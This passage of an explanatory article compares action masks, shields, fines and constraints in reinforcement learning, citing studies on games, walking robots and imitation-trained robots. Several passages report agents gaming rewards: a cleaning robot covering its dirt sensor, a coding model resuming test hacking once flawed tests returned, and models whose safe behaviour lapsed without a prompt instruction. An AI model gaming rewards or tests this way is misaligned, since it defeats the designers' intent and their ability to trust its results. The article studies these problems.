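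In the harder Doom scenarios, agents did better when they kept more buttons, including the ones for moving backward and sideways. In the Atari games, restricting the actions made no clear difference on average. In the racing game Enduro, agents with all 18 joystick actions beat agents with only the nine useful ones, although the extra actions had no new effects.

Dividing a continuous control into fixed steps usually helped. With continuous mouse movement, agents learned only the simplest Doom scenario. In the toy task, continuous control was the slowest to learn with one software library but did better than some of the button controls with another, so part of the difficulty came from the software.

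Merging buttons into one long list of combinations had no clear benefit. The list doubles with each on/off button, so eight buttons make 256 combinations. In the toy task, agents with separate buttons performed better as the number of actions grew. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent that chose the joystick direction and the fire button separately scored almost a quarter higher than the others.

Kanervisto and colleagues advise starting with only the necessary actions and adding the others once the agent can learn. This fits the formula, because most of the loss comes from incomplete learning early in training and from the excluded actions later.

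Newer work on shields finds the same early gain. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent with a shield earned a high reward early in training and rarely slipped into lava. An agent without one eventually earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training. In a second task, the unshielded agent never learned to escape a pursuer.

How much a restriction hurts performance also depends on when it is added. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that adding a shield to a finished policy can lead to safe but suboptimal behaviour, because most such shields intervene only when the agent is about to do something unsafe. Suppose a robot has learned a 10-step route past a hazard, and a safe route takes 14 steps. If the shield stops the robot after 8 steps and it has to return to the start, the trip takes 8 + 8 +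 14 = 30 steps. A robot that had trained with the shield could have taken the safe route from the beginning.

### Masks and fines as invalid actions multiply

A designer can also handle useless actions by penalizing the agent for choosing them. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared this with masking in a small strategy game. The agent earned 1 point when its worker harvested a resource and 1 more when the worker brought it home. Each game lasted at most 200 steps.

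At each step, the agent had to pick a cell of the map and give an order to the unit there. Usually only two cells held a unit it could command. With two such cells, a random pick is valid one time in eight on a 4-by-4 map and one time in 288 on a 24-by-24 map.

Some agents trained with a mask that hid the invalid cells. Others received no mask and a fine of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. Huang and Ontañón also took the masked agents and tested them with the mask removed. Each figure is an average over four training runs:

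| Map | Best return with a fine | Return with a mask | Return after the mask was removed | Invalid cells picked per game after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 1 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

On the three larger maps, the agents penalized for picking invalid cells learned almost nothing about harvesting, though nearly all of them learned to stop picking those cells. Raising the penalty to 1 point reduced the return to 0 even on the smallest map.

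*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann et al., 2026) gives a reason why training without a mask can go so badly. It describes an agent that has to walk down a corridor to a staircase and then use the action "descend". "Descend" is useless everywhere in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. The agent's neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, which the agent hasn't reached yet.

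They prove a bound on this effect for policies whose action scores are linear in a shared description of the state. If the agent has n actions and starts out equally likely to take each, the probability of "descend" on first reaching the staircase is at most

e^(−K) / n.

K is the total carry-over to the staircase from training steps in the corridor. With ten actions and K = 5, the probability of choosing "descend" at the staircase has dropped from 10% to at most 0.07%, so the agent would need about 1,500 visits to try it once. The bound assumes that the useless action is always worse than some valid one, and that the network's representations of the corridor and the staircase overlap. Zabounidis and colleagues measured this overlap in deep networks and found correlations between 0.4 and 0.8. A bonus for varied behaviour keeps the probability from falling to zero, but it also slows learning.

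Masking avoids the problem because the agent never tries "descend" in the corridor. So this work supports Huang and Ontañón's result, and it also suggests that an agent fined for an action in some states may avoid it in states where it is the right one.

### Legged robots with fewer reward terms

Penalties also take effort to tune, especially when a designer needs many of them. Engineers who train walking robots often use ten or more reward terms to keep the robots' joints within their limits, their bodies off the ground and their gaits natural. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) replaced most of these terms with constraints. Its robots received rewards for following a commanded velocity, saving torque and moving smoothly. Eleven constraints covered the rest, such as limits on how often a joint may leave its permitted range and how fast a foot may slide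 while touching the ground.

Unlike masks, these constraints still allow the robot to break them. The training method discourages violations by adding a penalty that rises steeply as the average cost approaches its limit.

The engineer still chooses the limits, but each one describes something measurable, so an engineer who wants the robot to lift its feet 10 cm can set that height directly. A reward coefficient doesn't correspond to a measurable quantity in this way, because its effect depends on the size of every other reward term.

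Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference on a simple walking task. A robot trained to move at 1 metre per second with little torque touched the ground with its body, let its feet slip and didn't trot. They corrected these faults one at a time:

| | Reward terms only | Rewards and constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of training and adjustment | 9 | 3 |
| Reward for velocity at the end | 0.87 | 0.92 |
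| Speed of foot slip at the end (m/s) | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Mismatch with the trot | 0.03 | 0.024 |

With rewards alone, they had to raise the coefficient for body contact from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000 to stop the contact. A coefficient of 10,000 for slipping stopped the slipping but reduced the reward for velocity from 0.96 to 0.78, so they had to go back to 1,000. Adding a reward for the trot then increased the slipping again. With constraints, the first limit they set for each fault worked. This is a single worked example by the people who designed the method, so it illustrates how constraints can reduce tuning but is weak evidence of how much they reduce it.

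Kim and colleagues' comparison across robots is stronger evidence. They tuned both methods for Raibo, a four-legged robot, then applied them to a robot twice as heavy, changing nothing except for an automatic adjustment for weight. The robot trained with constraints followed commands about as well as Raibo, while the one trained with twelve reward terms did much worse, because the terms had changed in size with the robot's body and were no longer balanced. Kim and colleagues eventually trained seven robots, weighing from 11 to 135 kg, by changing one reward coefficient and adjusting some constraint limits to suit each robot's size and shape.

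On Raibo, the constrained robot at first followed commands less accurately than the robot trained on rewards alone, with an average error of 0.50 against 0.36. When Kim and colleagues gave it the same velocity reward formula as the other robot, its error fell to 0.37 at a similar torque. So the loss came mostly from its original reward formula, not the constraints.

### What designers find natural

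The engineers in that comparison were experts in their own method. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) asked 51 people, both experts and non-experts, to put their own knowledge into learning agents. *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* compared reward shaping with other methods, including one the researchers developed, in which the designer tells the agent which situations are similar.

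Reward shaping seemed to come most naturally to most participants, both experts and non-experts. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that designers could, with little extra effort, combine it effectively with the new method.

The study had no group that removed actions, so it can't show that people shape rewards better than they restrict agents.

### What a masked agent never finds out

A mask helps during training because it keeps the agent from spending time on an action, but this also means the agent gathers no evidence about that action.

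Huang and Ontañón show this with an agent that has four actions. It gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities, with higher scores making actions more likely. All four scores start at 1, so each action has a probability of 25%. Now the designer masks the third action, which leaves the other three at 33% each. The agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. The update pushes the four scores in these proportions:

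+0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33.

The third score doesn't change, because the masked action had no part in the choice. If the designer had fined the third action 1 point instead, and the agent had tried it, the update would have been

+0.25, +0.25, −0.75, +0.25.

Only the fined agent, not the masked one, now has a lower score for the third action. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out an odd consequence of masking, that training lowers the scores of poor permitted actions more than those of forbidden ones.

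Suppose masked training ends with scores of 3, 0, 1 and 0, where the third action is forbidden. With the mask on, the agent takes the first action 91% of the time. Removing the mask lowers this to 81%, and the agent takes the forbidden action 11% of the time. It takes each of the poor permitted actions only 4% of the time. If it faces the same choice 20 times, it has about a 90% chance of taking the forbidden action at least once.

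The effect of removing a mask also depends on how many actions it blocked. Suppose one unit's score in the strategy game is 5 higher than every masked cell's, and ignore the other valid unit. With the mask removed, the agent picks that unit 91% of the time on a 4-by-4 map, which has 14 masked cells, but only 21% of the time on a 24-by-24 map, which has 574. This probably partly explains why Huang and Ontañón's agents did worse on larger maps once the mask was removed.

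In a real network, the score of a masked action drifts because it depends on parameters shared with other actions, but the drift doesn't reflect the results of taking that action. When the mask is lifted, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action is less likely to act on these untested scores than one that chooses at random according to the scores, although an untested score can still be the highest in an unfamiliar state.

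### When the restriction is absent

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) says that a designer may discard a shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, or keep it running as a monitor. Discarding the shield is safe if the finished policy lists one permitted action for each state, since the shield would have nothing to block. If the policy is a network that scores every action, the shield's mask is part of the policy, and removing it changes the policy.

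Zabounidis and colleagues report that in difficult games with many possible actions, the performance of agents trained only with masks collapsed when the masks were removed. Huang and Ontañón were more optimistic about their agents, which kept part of their skill without masks and, on the larger maps, still did far better than agents trained with penalties.

Both tests may understate the danger when a restriction was meant to prevent an exploit. An invalid move in a game only wastes a turn, so an agent that makes one has no reason to make another. But the cleaning robot earns a point for laying a rug over dirt. If the designer removed "cover" during training and the action is available again in the building where the robot works, the robot may try it by accident. If it is still learning from the sensor, it will then cover dirt more often.

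A language model can show the same dependence on a rule in its prompt, even when no action is missing. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes models trained to respond safely with a safety instruction in the prompt, then tested without it. The training run with the highest reward, 0.855 against 0.793 and 0.784 for two others, showed no improvement on new prompts once the instruction was removed. That run used a different training method and far more prompts than the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Still, a high score with the restriction in place is weak evidence of how a model will behave without it.

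Leaving an action out of the training examples doesn't teach a robot to avoid it. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports experiments on robots that had learned by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards, and that already knew how to do a task the researchers wanted to prohibit. In one version, the researchers continued training only on permitted tasks, and the robots still reached the prohibited target in 99.7% of attempts on one set of tasks and 100% on another.

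An agent penalized for a bad outcome has an advantage here because it has experienced that outcome, but this may not be enough to keep it safe. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), agents trained without a shield still reached unsafe states in all but one environment after training, while agents that kept their shield never did.

The legged robots did better. Their constraints applied only in training, where the penalty for approaching a limit showed the learner directly where the limits were. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the physical Raibo exceeded its joint-angle limit at a rate of 0.007, below the 0.025 allowed in training, and its joint speed and torque were also within bounds. The robot had also practised on varied simulated ground, so the constraints alone don't explain this result.

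### Training with a restriction and a lesson

A designer can both prevent an action and teach the agent about it. Zabounidis and colleagues train their agents with a mask and also train the same network to predict, from what the agent observes, which actions are valid. When the true mask isn't available, the agent uses its own predictions as a mask. They report a score of 43.2 with predicted masks, compared with 43.9 for the comparison that used true masks.

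The prediction task also changes what the network learns. Under ordinary masking, the network represented valid and invalid states similarly, with a correlation near 0.8, because nothing in training required it to tell them apart. With the prediction task, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Mistakes in predicting the validity of common actions such as walking hardly matter, but a mistake on a rare and necessary action, such as "descend", can stop the agent from finishing the task. The training method therefore gives more weight to the predictions that would change the agent's behaviour most. This doubled performance without true masks compared with a standard weighting.

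The robots that imitated demonstrations needed training on permitted tasks as well as on stopping. Adding examples of stopping and holding still reduced the rate of reaching the prohibited target to 3.4% on one set of tasks and 0.3% on the other. Training only on stopping also kept that rate low, but success on permitted tasks fell to zero.

When a shield replaces unsafe choices, the designer can also penalize the agent each time it proposes one, so the agent learns that the proposal was bad without the harm taking place. In the example with four actions, if these penalties lowered the forbidden action's score from 1 to −3, the agent would take that action with a probability of about 0.2% once the shield was removed, instead of 11%. Over 1,000 steps of the same choice, it would still probably take the action at least once.

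If the designer fines proposals, the agent may learn to avoid the action in states where it is allowed, as the agent in the corridor did with "descend", and the designer again has to choose an amount. A fine also doesn't remove the incentive behind a loophole. In the coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the model had almost completely stopped hacking, but it started again soon after the flawed tests returned. A robot that keeps learning from the sensor after the fines stop could likewise return to covering dirt, though more slowly than a robot that had never been fined.

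The combination also depends on the designer's description of what to forbid, because a network trained to predict a mask also learns the mask's omissions. If the mask doesn't forbid laying a rug over the sensor, the network will predict that this action is valid.
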